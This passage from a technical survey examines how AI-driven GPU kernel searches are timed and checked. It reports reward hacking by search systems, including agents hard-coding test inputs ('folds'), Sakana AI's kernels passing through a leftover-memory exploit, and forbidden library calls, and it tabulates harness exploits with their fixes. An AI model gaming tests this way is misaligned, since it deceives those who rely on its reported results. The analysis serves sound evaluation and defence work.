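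Timing the winner again on fresh runs corrects the reported gain. The new reading played no part in the choice, so it has no winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, finds that using separate data for choosing and for estimating brings the bias close to zero. This leaves less data for each step, but the drawback is small in a kernel search because only one program needs the extra runs. If the search instead times its three best candidates again and reports the fastest reading, some of the bias returns.

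A fresh run on the same machine can repeat an error caused by memory layout or an unusual device, so changing more of the setup makes the test stronger. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a protocol for tuning the software that serves language models, registers each comparison before running it. One winner had a certified speedup of 11.03x but reached only 0.79x against a newly derived baseline on a device that the search had not used. Because both the baseline and the device had changed, the drop reflects far more than a correction for noise.

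Simulators and instruction counts remove the random error, but both can have systematic errors that more runs cannot correct. When Mytkowicz and colleagues changed the link order on a simulated processor, the speedup from O3 for one program still ranged from 0.8x to 1.1x. Simulation can also be slow. Shypula and colleagues ran more than 42.8 million simulations in gem5 to label their data, and they had to exclude some test cases that took over two minutes to simulate. Instruction counts take less computation but can rank programs wrongly, as they did for Schardl's two matrix multiplications.

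In scoring a CUDA kernel, *OptiML* (Bhattacharjee, Ping and colleagues, 2026) gives the most weight to measured running time but also rewards moving less data, executing fewer instructions or using more of the chip's capacity. These other measurements help the search find out why a kernel is slow.

### A 12-day search on a FuriosaAI accelerator

Chun's case study used several of these remedies on a noisy device. In September 2026, a competition asked teams to speed up three kernels from the language model Gemma 4 12B on the RNGD, an AI chip from the company FuriosaAI. Chun's search ran for 12 days with agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Up to 36 agents worked at once, but they shared one account, and the competition's scheduler allowed each account only two active jobs of at most 70 seconds.

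| Kernel | Baseline cycles | Final cycles | Speedup | Final cycles ÷ cycles needed to move the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projection | 250,514 | 66,817 | 3.75x | 1.22 |
| Attention output projection | 404,633 | 36,227 | 11.17x | 1.25 |
| Feed-forward block | 3,703,473 | 193,246 | 19.16x | 1.11 |

The geometric mean speedup was 9.293x. Much of the difference in speedup between the kernels comes from the baselines, since the original feed-forward block took 21 times as long as needed to move its weights. The result placed seventh of 79 teams on the public board. The sixth and eighth teams were within 0.4% of it, and two gradings of the same code could differ by up to 1.0%, so noise could have decided the exact rank.

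To save device time, the search at first relied on the compiler's schedule, a planned cycle count for each kernel. A candidate normally ran on the chip only if the schedule predicted a gain of at least 3%, and the search then accepted or rejected it based on one or two runs. The predictions were poor. Four candidates with predicted gains of 6.7% to 14% gained at most 2.7% on the chip, and the 18 accepted changes took between 1.75 and 2.38 times as long as planned. The schedule did reflect large changes in a kernel's structure, so Chun kept it as a filter and based the final choice on device runs. Most single changes gained less than the 3% minimum, so the search began to accept smaller gains and combine them in one best version of each kernel.

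Detecting smaller gains required better measurements. The chip has two clusters of processing units, and the host starts them one after the other with a delay that varies from run to run. The competition's first grader timed both clusters together, so the score included this delay. The delay added a median of 12,500 cycles to the measured time of the attention output kernel, about a third of that kernel's final running time. When Chun ran the same code again a few minutes later, the measured time for this kernel typically differed by 8.5%, compared with less than 1% for the other two kernels.

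The organizers then introduced a grader that timed each cluster separately. With this grader, the standard deviation of repeated readings was 0.64% of the mean for the attention output kernel, 0.70% for the projection kernel and 0.24% for the feed-forward block. Timing the clusters separately helped more than any practical number of repeats under the old grader would have.

Late in the run, every candidate had to pass an acceptance test against the current best kernel. The test submitted the two programs in pairs, one second apart and in alternating order, and calculated for each pair

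$$g = \ln\frac{\text{candidate's score}}{\text{current best's score}}$$

The candidate passed if *z*, the mean of *g* over 11 pairs divided by its standard error, was at least 1.64. The test could stop after five pairs if *z* was above 4 or below −2. With noise of 0.64% per reading, the standard error over 11 pairs is about 0.27%, so a measured gain of roughly 0.45% is just enough to pass. The search submitted a new version to the competition only if the estimated gain was also at least 0.5%.

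One change that passed divided the feed-forward block's last multiplication between the clusters in a new way. The agent's first version read memory more slowly than the existing kernel did. A rewritten version moved the weights in larger pieces and passed with a *z* of 8.07, and the official time fell by 2.8%, from 241,250 to 234,468 cycles.

Chun hoped pairing would cancel noise that affected both programs. If two readings each have variance *σ*² and their correlation is *ρ*, the variance of their difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.9, pairing would remove 90% of the variance. Over 1,354 pairs the correlation was −0.001, so pairing removed none of the variance. The two jobs ran at the same time in only 35% of the pairs that Chun could check, and the scheduler's output did not show which device ran each job. Alternating the order still protected against steady drift, but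 otherwise the test was an ordinary comparison of repeated runs.

The test also passed useless changes more often than its threshold suggests. A *z* of 1.64 corresponds to a 5% error rate in large samples, but with 5 to 11 pairs the rate is about 7% to 9%, and early stopping and repeated tests raise it further. At that rate, 12 to 16 of the search's 174 tests would have passed the *z* threshold even if none of the changes had helped. The 0.5% minimum gain was meant to reject these false positives. The test also had no label for slower programs, so the agents could not tell harmful ideas from harmless ones. It labelled 110 results "flat", including four with a *z* below −8, which were almost certainly slower.

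Chun did not test the system with individual parts removed, so the 9.293x result does not show how much the acceptance test contributed. The agents wrote small programs that generated 337 variants of existing designs. Only four of these won their races, and only one passed the acceptance test.

The search also produced kernels that scored well without being generally faster. The original grader always used the same input data, and the agents proposed writing facts about that data into the code. One kernel hard-coded the position of the token being processed, 137, and so avoided calculating values that depend on it. A timing test cannot catch these shortcuts, which Chun calls folds, because they do make the kernel faster on the inputs it was built for.

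Chun accepted the folds at first to see how far they could raise the score. The new grader used three sets of inputs, and by Chun's reading of its code, 6 of the 10 folds would have failed. Chun banned folds, briefly allowed the four that still worked, and then banned them permanently. The automatic checks had not stopped the folds because nobody had built the planned check for suspicious constants and the language model judge had instructions to let them through.

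Chun now considers folds cheating. To prevent them, Chun recommends banning them in the first instructions to the agents and varying the test inputs from the start. The final kernels contain no folds, and the reported results leave out all 44 competition entries that used them. Chun did not report those entries to the organizers, and they stayed on the public board until higher-scoring entries without folds replaced them.

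## Correctness tests that decide which timings count

A harness counts a timing only if the candidate passes the correctness test, so the test is part of the fitness score. The folds in Chun's search passed this test because the original grader's inputs never changed.

A single error that the correctness test misses can decide a whole search. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates, of which 95 are correct, with speedups of up to 1.5x, and five are wrong. The test rejects four of the wrong ones but accepts the fifth, which returns zeros without calculating anything and runs 50 times as fast as the baseline. The test classifies 99 of the 100 candidates correctly, yet the search keeps the wrong program because it is the fastest. The hardware limits how fast a correct program can run, but a program that doesn't have to return the right answer can finish almost at once, so any error the test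 overlooks can lead to a better time.

### The standard test and its tolerance

Most kernel benchmarks use some version of KernelBench's test. The harness draws a few random inputs of one fixed shape, runs the candidate and the reference on each, and compares the outputs number by number. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives the rule that PyTorch's `allclose` function applies to a candidate's value *x* and the reference value *y*:

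$$|x - y| \le \mathrm{atol} + \mathrm{rtol}\cdot|y|$$

Here atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01 and now uses 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

The harness can't demand identical outputs, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions affects the result. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A fast kernel splits a long sum among many threads, so it adds in a different order from the reference. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) notes that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit.

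A tolerance for rounding can also hide missing work. Take a filter that combines 16 readings between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1/2 for the latest, 1/4 for the one before it, and so on:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{16} \frac{x_k}{2^k}$$

A candidate kernel that stops after the latest eight of the sixteen readings does half the work, and the terms it skips add up to at most 0.0039. With both tolerances at 0.01, it passes on every input in that range, however many the harness draws. With both at 0.0001, it fails on typical inputs, but a kernel that skips only the two oldest readings still passes because they contribute less than 0.00005. The first kernel fails even at 0.01 on some inputs outside that range. If the latest eight readings are 0 and the earlier eight are 1,000, the right answer is 3.89 and the kernel returns 0, while the test permits an error of only 0.049.

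Testing on a single fixed shape can also hide errors. Sarkar describes a faulty softmax kernel that loads each row into a block whose size is a power of two. The kernel should fill any spare positions with minus infinity, so that they add nothing to the total, but it fills them with 0, so each adds *e*⁰ = 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, every share comes out as 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of 256 numbers leaves no spare positions, so the error doesn't appear at that width. The kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen shapes and on none of 10 regular ones.

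Sarkar wrote this kernel and eight other faulty ones for the study, so they show which errors can pass but not how often language models make them. Some of the kernels are also less convincing as examples. One omits a factor of one half and returns twice the right value, an error that a tolerance of 0.01 would catch on ordinary inputs.

Comparing outputs matters more as models improve. Ouyang and colleagues found that reasoning models produced fewer incorrect kernels than other models, mainly because fewer of their kernels failed to compile or run, but that all the models had similar trouble producing the right values.

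### New inputs from the same generator

Tests on a fixed set of inputs can miss a lot, as a competition in the summer of 2026 showed. The GPU MODE community asked for fast kernels for QR factorization, which writes a matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix and an upper triangular one. Some participants built their entries with AI coding agents. The winning kernel passed every test and ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's routine.

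Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, ran the five fastest entries on 1,050 test cases from the organizers' own generator, with the same accuracy limits and GPU model. The winner failed 155, the next four failed 46, 327, 3 and 357, and the baseline failed none. Four of the five entries contained code that recognized the generator's matrices. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a nearly rank-deficient pattern, factored only 768 of their 1,024 columns.

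The accuracy limits were not especially loose. When Fountoulakis and colleagues rounded the baseline's inputs to a 16-bit format, the baseline failed 8 of the 12 cases used for scoring. Testing each submission on fresh inputs would have been a better defence. If the winner fails 15% of cases at random, it has about a 15% chance of passing 12 new ones. The fourth entry, which failed 3 cases in 1,050, would still pass 12 new ones about 97% of the time.

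### The contract-grade verifier

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) replaced the single comparison with twelve checks, each for a property that a correct kernel should have. They tested a public collection of kernels from Dr. Kernel, a system for training models to write Triton kernels. The collection does not record correctness separately, so they counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. After they removed kernels that their tools could not test fairly, 2,638 remained, and ten of the twelve checks applied to them.

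| What the check requires | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Infinities and invalid values appear where the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| A 32-bit running total for 16-bit inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Small error when the order of a sum changes | 351 | 13.7% |
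| Correct in 32-bit and both 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Same treatment of extremely small numbers | 238 | 9.3% |
| Correct on inputs that expose a bad summation order | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical output on five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

At least one violation occurred in 62.1% of the kernels. In 39.5%, the fault did not depend on any tolerance: the kernel lost an invalid value, gave different results on repeated runs, overwrote an earlier result, crashed or failed to run. One matrix-multiplication kernel had a recorded speedup of 4.04x because it returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result.

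Most of the 39.5% comes from the check in the table's first row. Without it, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% to 42.9%. A calculation with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, returns a marker called NaN ("not a number"), which normally spreads through later calculations, revealing the error. Many GPU functions that pick the larger of two numbers return the other number if one is NaN, so a kernel that uses them can turn NaN into an ordinary value. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement for a PyTorch module should treat NaN as the module does, since hiding a NaN turns a visible training failure into silently corrupted data. This matters much less to someone whose inputs and results are always finite.

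KernelBench's original test accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and the verifier accepted only 14 that the test rejected. With the tolerance at 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed the test and failed the verifier. A stricter test of the same property accepts a subset of what the looser one accepts, so Shah and Shrestha are mistaken when they argue that the two would disagree in both directions. The lopsided split shows that the verifier is stricter, but whether it is right to reject the extra kernels depends on its individual checks.

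Their other defences are better. They ran the verifier on seven kernels of their own, and all seven passed every check that applied. They had used six of them to set the tolerances, so the seventh is the fairest trial. That kernel calculates gradients for a family of recurrent networks, and they had verified it separately against double-precision arithmetic. It is 8 to 78 times slower than an established library's version. The check on other shapes applied to only one of the seven kernels, so the trial provides little evidence about that check. An earlier trial exposed a missing input check in one of their kernels, and they fixed it.

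They also added errors of known size to correct operations, and each threshold they tested this way lay between ordinary rounding error and a real error. Their copy of the standard test agreed with KernelBench's code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels, which supports the count of 1,487 kernels but not the verifier's reasons for rejecting them. They traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, 8 wrong only under some tolerances and 7 outside the scope of the audit. They chose this sample to cover every type of failure, so its proportions do not carry over to all 1,487 kernels.

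### KernelAudit

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six validators, including those of KernelBench, CUDA Agent and KernelGYM (Dr. Kernel's test environment), by running them on 716 kernels and comparing each verdict with that of a slower audit. The audit checks the output values, whether the timer covers all the work, and whether the kernel does the main calculation itself. For the last check, it replaces the result of a suspected library call with random noise and checks whether the kernel's output changes.

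When the audit was conclusive, 52% to 67% of the kernels that a validator had accepted failed it. The validators also rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

Most of these failures are forbidden library calls. In the two main collections, the audit found them in 52% to 68% of accepted kernels, and wrong values in 4% to 10%. A tighter tolerance can catch only wrong values. The validator from Sakana AI's robust-kbench benchmark has a tolerance a thousand times tighter than KernelGYM's. Wrong values appeared in 4% of the kernels accepted by robust-kbench and 9% of those accepted by KernelGYM, but about 70% of accepted kernels failed the audit in both cases.

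Li and colleagues set the ban on library calls for these collections; the original prompts contained no such general ban. A library call may satisfy someone who only wants faster code, but it is no evidence that the search can write a fast kernel. By the standard of the human reviewers, who allowed openly declared library calls, 44% to 52% of accepted kernels in the main collections were faulty, compared with 56% to 71% by the audit's standard. The two reviewers disagreed on 29 of the 120 kernels they examined, so even experts who can inspect the code do not always agree on what a task allows.

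The audit found no timing violations, but it missed a test kernel that Li and colleagues built to hide work from the timer.

### The cost of stricter tests

Strict tests leave many tasks without a usable kernel. Li and colleagues used each validator to select from five candidates for each of 232 tasks. The validators produced a kernel for 40% to 91% of tasks, and reviewers judged 15% to 41% of those kernels unsafe. The audit produced a kernel for only 27% of tasks. Of those 62 kernels, one was unsafe and one was not reviewed. Missing evidence caused most of the drop, since the audit left 789 of the 1,160 candidates undecided and failed only 187. The audit lost few useful speedups. By its own standard, it produced a sound kernel with a credible speedup on 6 tasks, compared with 3 to 5 for the validators.

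The audit also takes longer, at about 7.5 minutes compared with about 77 seconds for a weaker test in one part of the experiment. A search can save time by running the slower checks only on its leading candidates. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a search that compares every candidate with the reference but tests extreme values, unseen shapes and memory only for each new best. One kernel passed at every shape but overflowed its 16-bit number format on extreme inputs. Rejecting it cut the best speedup on that task at that point from 1.62x to about 0.48x.

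A tighter tolerance can also reject correct kernels. Shah and Shrestha cite another study by Sarkar, which fitted the tolerance to each operation. Detection of faulty cases rose from 73% to 82%, but false rejections rose from none to 20 out of 1,882. Shah and Shrestha instead calculate a tolerance from the way rounding errors accumulate, roughly

$$4\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N} \times \text{scale}$$

where *N* is the number of terms in a sum and *ε* is the relative spacing of the number format. For 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, this gives 0.00003 times the scale of the values, about 300 times tighter than 0.01.

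No formula can decide which number format a kernel may use. A 16-bit running total is hard to justify for long sums. If it adds ones, it stops at 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049. TF32 avoids this problem by rounding only the inputs to each multiplication and keeping a 32-bit total. A tolerance loose enough for TF32 may also let a kernel skip small terms, but a tighter one can exclude TF32, even though PyTorch offers it.

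The choice of number format can affect the results more than the other checks do. When Shah and Shrestha tested 213 kernels from the AI CUDA Engineer's archive, all failed, mainly because they were written only for 32-bit numbers. Without the precision checks, 20% failed. The format matters less in the Dr. Kernel audit. The share with a violation is still 61.9% when the matrix-multiplication tasks, where TF32 has the most effect, are excluded, and 54.7% when the checks most open to a dispute over tolerance are excluded. A fair task should state the permitted formats in advance and give the baseline the same choice, as *KernelBench-Verified*, which also uses hidden inputs, did in its BF16 comparison.

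### Formal equivalence checking

A proof can cover untested inputs. Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, a tool that runs two kernels with symbols in place of numbers to get a formula for each output. It then uses algebra to prove the formulas equal even when they look different, as with a simple softmax kernel and a version that first subtracts the largest value. Volta also checks for data races, in which one thread reads or writes memory that another is changing, so the proof holds whatever order the threads run in. It would reject the filter that stops after eight readings, because the filter's formula lacks the skipped terms.

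Volta proved that a convolution kernel written by a language model matched a simple reference, even though the kernel used a different method. The kernel ran at 180% of PyTorch's speed. Volta's algebraic check took less than three minutes in every test, which is practical for checking a search's final kernel but slow for checking every candidate.

These proofs treat numbers as exact. Volta assumes that conversion between number formats changes nothing, so it would not detect a 16-bit total that stops growing at 2,048 or a value that overflows. It also needs fixed shapes and cannot handle kernels whose memory accesses or branches depend on the data, such as those that select the largest values in a list. It does not support square roots, which many normalization layers use. To save time, it compares one block of threads from each kernel and assumes the others behave the same way.

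Proofs about rounding need theorems about finite precision, and few such theorems exist in machine-checked form. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, the main library for the proof language Lean, and found 13 results on numerical methods among about 182,000. They are building a library of error bounds, each covering every input that meets its assumptions. They plan to use these bounds to choose inputs and checks for kernels, but have not yet published a design.

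## The AI CUDA Engineer and its withdrawn speedup claims

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its search system, the AI CUDA Engineer, had written GPU kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Within a day, people outside the company ran some of the kernels and found that the company's test harness had accepted programs that did not perform the required computation. Sakana AI apologized and withdrew the claim, and in September it published a second paper with a stricter harness.

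### The announcement

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a system with four stages. First, a language model rewrites a KernelBench task so that the network's weights are explicit inputs. It then translates the PyTorch code into a CUDA kernel, with up to ten attempts and a summary of the errors after each failure. The third stage is an evolutionary search of ten generations with four kernels each, written by several models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt includes up to five correct earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest. The fourth stage stores finished kernels and supplies related ones as examples for new tasks. The language models cost about $15 per kernel.

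The paper gives these results for KernelBench's 250 tasks on an H100 GPU.

| | Over eager PyTorch | Over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a kernel at least as fast as the baseline | 186 | 149 |
| Median speedup on those tasks | 1.52x | 2.24x |
| Median speedup on all tasks | 1.34x | 1.49x |

The typical speedup was therefore far below 10x. The headline relied on a few extreme results, such as 57x for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and 84x for a sequence of operations that starts with a 3D convolution. A few false results can produce a headline like this but barely change a median. The 1.52x median also excludes the 64 tasks on which the search did not match PyTorch.

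Lange and colleagues measured only the forward pass, the calculation a network performs when someone uses it, and not the backward pass that training also needs. Some news reports nevertheless described the result as faster training.

The paper's tables contain one sign that the timings were unreliable. Dividing a kernel's speedup over eager PyTorch by its speedup over torch.compile cancels out the kernel's own time, so the ratio should be the same for every kernel on a task. For the cross-entropy loss, the ratio was 3.7 for the translated kernel (8.97x and 2.45x) but 1.0 for the optimized kernel (5.16x and 5.17x). Unless the paired figures come from different kernels, at least one baseline time changed a great deal between the two measurements. The optimized kernel also had a lower speedup over eager PyTorch than the translated kernel, from which the search started.

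### A result left in memory

One of the published kernels had a claimed speedup of 150x. A user who timed it found it about three times slower than PyTorch, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. The two measurements differ by a factor of about 450, far more than timing noise can explain. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the result to a subtle bug in Sakana AI's code.

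*AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a Japanese page of collected posts, dates Sakana AI's statement on X to 22 February. In it, the company said its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in some cases. It said the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana AI apologized for the oversight, said it had made the harness more robust, and promised to revise the paper.

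The statement does not explain how the memory exploit worked. A commenter on the same page thought that the result of the preceding calculation had been mistaken for the candidate program's output. PyTorch's handling of GPU memory makes this possible. Suppose a harness runs the reference program and gets the correct output, 3, 8, 1, 5. It saves a copy for the comparison and releases the GPU memory that held the output. PyTorch keeps that block for reuse without erasing it. When the candidate requests memory for an output of the same size, it may receive the same block, with the correct numbers still in it. If the candidate then writes only the first number, or writes nothing, the harness still reads 3, 8, 1, 5 and finds a match.

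A harness like this checks that the output array holds the right numbers, but not that the candidate calculated them. Fresh random inputs do not expose the flaw, because the harness calculates the right answer for each new input and leaves that in memory too. A tighter tolerance does not help either, since the leftover numbers match exactly. The kernel does little or none of the calculation, so its measured running time is short.

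### How the search came to prefer the flaw

A search can produce such a kernel by accident, through an ordinary programming mistake such as starting too few threads or returning before all the results are written. Suppose 1% of kernels contain a mistake that leaves the old answer in place. A search that tests 40 kernels then has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of including at least one of them. The harness marks that kernel as correct, and the search ranks it first because it finishes sooner than any kernel that does the whole calculation.

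The search can then spread the mistake. The AI CUDA Engineer's prompts end with the fastest kernel so far that was judged correct. If that kernel is broken, the prompt presents it to the models as the best example to learn from, and a bug that would be rare in single attempts can become common among the fastest kernels.

In the AI newsletter *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) calls the case reward hacking and compares it to a system marking its own homework. Sakana AI also called it reward hacking and used the word "cheat" in quotation marks. Both accounts describe a search that got a high score without doing the work. Neither shows that a model understood the harness and set out to deceive it.

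Commentators disagreed about whether Sakana AI should have noticed the problem. In a post on the Japanese page, the AI researcher Shane Gu criticized the company for announcing the result without running even intuitive tests. The commenter who had suggested the leftover result replied to such criticism that this kind of flaw could be detected only in hindsight. The speed of the discovery supports Gu, since outsiders needed only the published kernels and a separate timing script, and Sakana AI could have run the same test before the announcement. Lange and colleagues say that they checked their fastest kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, but such a check can pass a broken kernel if the reference's answer remains in memory. To its credit, Sakana AI had released the kernels with their claimed speedups, which allowed others to find the error quickly.

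### What Sakana AI withdrew

Sakana AI's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary corrected results would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That corresponds to speedups of 1.1x to 2x. By August 2026, the web address of the original announcement showed only the abstract of the September paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The abstract does not mention speedups of 10 to 100 times.

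| Claim from February 2025 | Status |
|---|---|
| Kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch | Withdrawn |
| A reliable correctness check on every kernel | Revised: the amended paper admits the memory exploit |
| At least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median of 1.52x | Still in the amended paper |
| At least 50x on diagonal matrices and fused 3D convolutions | Still in the amended paper, but the September paper lists these tasks as compromised |
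| Correct translation of about 91% of tasks | Still in the amended paper |

The exploit occurred "in a small percentage of cases" according to the amended February paper, and in "a number of cases" according to the statement on X. Neither gives a figure, so readers cannot tell how many of the 186 successes depended on it.

The best independent evidence on the remaining claims comes from Wiedemann and colleagues, who re-timed Sakana AI's kernels and found average speedups of 1.01x on Level 1 and 1.61x on Level 2. Their sample was small, but the results are close to Ha's estimate and far from the speedups originally announced.

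### Compromised tasks

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reports results from a newer version of the search on KernelBench's 200 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13x, well above that of Kevin-32B, a model that another company had trained specifically to write kernels. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49x. Both averages come from the newer system, which used later language models, so they do not correct the February results.

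To find these tasks, they applied rules like METR's and also asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to identify tasks whose PyTorch code was inefficient or did redundant work. They listed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them based only on Claude's judgement.

If both figures are ordinary means, the excluded tasks must have averaged about 5.2x. One of them applies a 3D convolution, averages the result over all channels and takes a softmax across the channels. Only one channel remains after the averaging, and the softmax of a single number is always 1, so the output is the same constant for any input. The search found a kernel that writes this constant and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source code still contains the convolution loops, but the output doesn't depend on them, so the compiler can delete them.

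That kernel returns the right answer, and so does one that multiplies by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as PyTorch. A speedup this large is physically plausible because the reference code for the diagonal task does a needless general multiplication. For the same reason, the speedup is weak evidence of how well the search writes kernels for tasks with sensible baselines.

The results table in the February paper highlights four kernels from Level 1 and four from Level 2. Two of the Level 1 kernels and all four Level 2 kernels solve tasks that the September paper lists as compromised. Repairing the memory exploit would not have removed these speedups, because they come from flaws in the benchmark's tasks rather than in the harness.

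However, the real gains may be larger than 1.49x. The excluded tasks include a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, which looks like an ordinary opportunity to fuse operations. Lange and colleagues may therefore have discarded real speedups along with false ones.

### The revised search

The newer search runs for ten generations. In each generation, several language models, including o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, propose eight kernels. Three verifiers, which are language models with specialized prompts, then read each kernel's code. One predicts whether it will compile, another looks for memory errors, and the third judges whether its output will be numerically correct. Each verifier approves or rejects the kernel, and the four kernels with the most approvals are tested and timed on GPUs.

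Another language model wrote the verifiers' prompts and improved them over 20 rounds of feedback. The final accuracy was 82% for compilation, 80% for memory and 73% for numerical correctness. Half the kernels in each test set were correct, so guessing would have scored 50%. Each set contained only 30 kernels, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 to 8 percentage points, and the ranking of the three verifiers is uncertain. Lange and colleagues report that the prompts also worked on about 20 kernels not used in tuning.

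A verifier that is wrong a fifth of the time cannot certify a kernel, so the search uses verifiers only to choose which kernels to test on the GPU. The GPU test still decides whether a kernel counts as correct. A verifier's mistake either wastes one test on a broken kernel or discards a good one. With the verifiers, the share of tested kernels that worked rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes.

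One generation takes about nine minutes: three for timing, two for correctness tests, one for compilation and three for the models to write and read code. A full search takes about 1.5 hours on four GPUs and costs around $5 in model fees, a third of the February figure.

Lange and colleagues also varied parts of the search on four tasks. Five models together tended to find faster kernels than one or two. Showing the models the five best earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, gave more consistent gains than showing them only the single best kernel or ten random ones. Summaries of profiling data also helped. These results suggest which choices help, but four tasks are too few to estimate reliably by how much.

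### robust-kbench

The new harness, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes, ways of setting the network's weights, and random seeds. A kernel must pass all of these tests, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.00001. The harness then does 25 warm-up runs and averages the running times of the next 2,000. Its 12 tasks, four of which are backward passes, come from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits (MNIST), the image network ResNet-18, and the language model Llama, among others.

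Lange and colleagues summarize the forward-pass results as speedups of up to 2.5x, but their table of results for different GPUs contains higher values. These are the table's H100 figures for the eight forward passes.

| Kernel | Over eager PyTorch | Over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm (normalization) | 12.52x | 0.18x |
| Llama RMSNorm (normalization) | 3.93x | 2.39x |
| MNIST convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40x | 5.49x |
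| MNIST linear layer with ReLU | 2.65x | 5.58x |
| ResNet block | 2.49x | 2.59x |
| MNIST linear layer | 2.21x | 6.16x |
| Llama feed-forward block | 1.00x | 1.02x |
| MNIST cross-entropy | 0.91x | 24.87x |

They note that speedups vary with the evaluation settings, which may explain why the table and the summary differ. The choice of baseline matters more. On LayerNorm, eager PyTorch took about 70 times as long as torch.compile, so a kernel 12.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch still took more than five times as long as torch.compile. On cross-entropy, however, torch.compile took about 27 times as long as eager PyTorch.

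Users can choose the faster PyTorch setting for each operation, and against that baseline the geometric mean speedup of the eight kernels is about 1.45x, compared with 2.6x over eager PyTorch alone. Five of the eight are still more than twice as fast as the better setting, a useful result that a stricter harness supports. The backward passes gained much less, with speedups of 0.97x to 1.20x over eager PyTorch.

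The search helped more on some tasks than on others. Lange and colleagues compared it with taking the best of 40 attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7. That simpler method reached a 2.1x speedup on the linear layer, almost as good as the search's 2.21x, and 1.83x on cross-entropy, twice the search's result. But it reached only 0.39x on the linear layer with ReLU and produced no working kernel for the ResNet block.

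### Performance on unseen input shapes

Although robust-kbench checks correctness at several input shapes, the search timed each kernel at only one. Lange and colleagues therefore timed some finished kernels at shapes the search had not used. The advantage over PyTorch shrank at the new shapes for LayerNorm and the small linear layer with ReLU, but the kernel for the ResNet block kept its advantage.

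The kernels had to be correct at other sizes, but the fitness score measured their speed at only one shape. A search can therefore improve its score by choosing a block size or a division of work among threads that suits the timed shape but is inefficient for others. Lange and colleagues suggest that simpler operations are more prone to this kind of overfitting, but three tasks are too few to establish that as a rule. The result does show that an accurate speedup measurement at one shape can mislead someone whose inputs have different sizes.

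### The kernel archive

Sakana AI also released the kernels from its February experiments under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. The archive contains 30,615 kernels with their speedups, error messages and profiling data, and the February paper describes 17,481 of them as correct. That count appears to be wrong, because the paper lists 3,271 correct and 2,249 incorrect kernels for Level 3, but its two categories of error for that level add up to 3,271. If the paper swapped the two figures, the total number of correct kernels is 16,459.

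Lange and colleagues intended the archive partly as training data for models that write kernels. Its correctness labels came from the same harness that accepted leftover results, so a model trained to imitate the fastest "correct" kernels could learn the exploit.

Later researchers have mostly run their own checks when using the archive. Wiedemann and colleagues retimed its kernels, Shah and Shrestha ran some of them through their contract-grade verifier, and NVIDIA filtered the archive for exploits.

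## Exploits of the timing harness and the defences against them

Using a leftover result, as happened with Sakana AI's harness, is one of many ways a candidate can score well without doing the work faster. Each exploit breaks an assumption behind the harness about the programs being timed. The table sorts the published cases by which of five assumptions they break.

| Assumption | How a candidate breaks it | Usual fix |
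|---|---|---|
| The timed work is all the work | Some of the work runs outside the timed interval | Wait for the whole GPU before stopping the clock |
| The candidate computed its output in this run | It returns a stored or leftover result | Use new inputs and new memory for every run |
| The candidate does the computation itself | It calls an existing library routine | Check which kernels ran |
| The test inputs are unpredictable | Its code works only on the inputs in the test | Draw varied inputs that the model has not seen |
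| The task needs every step it lists | It skips steps that cannot change the answer | Repair or remove the task |

### Work outside the timed interval

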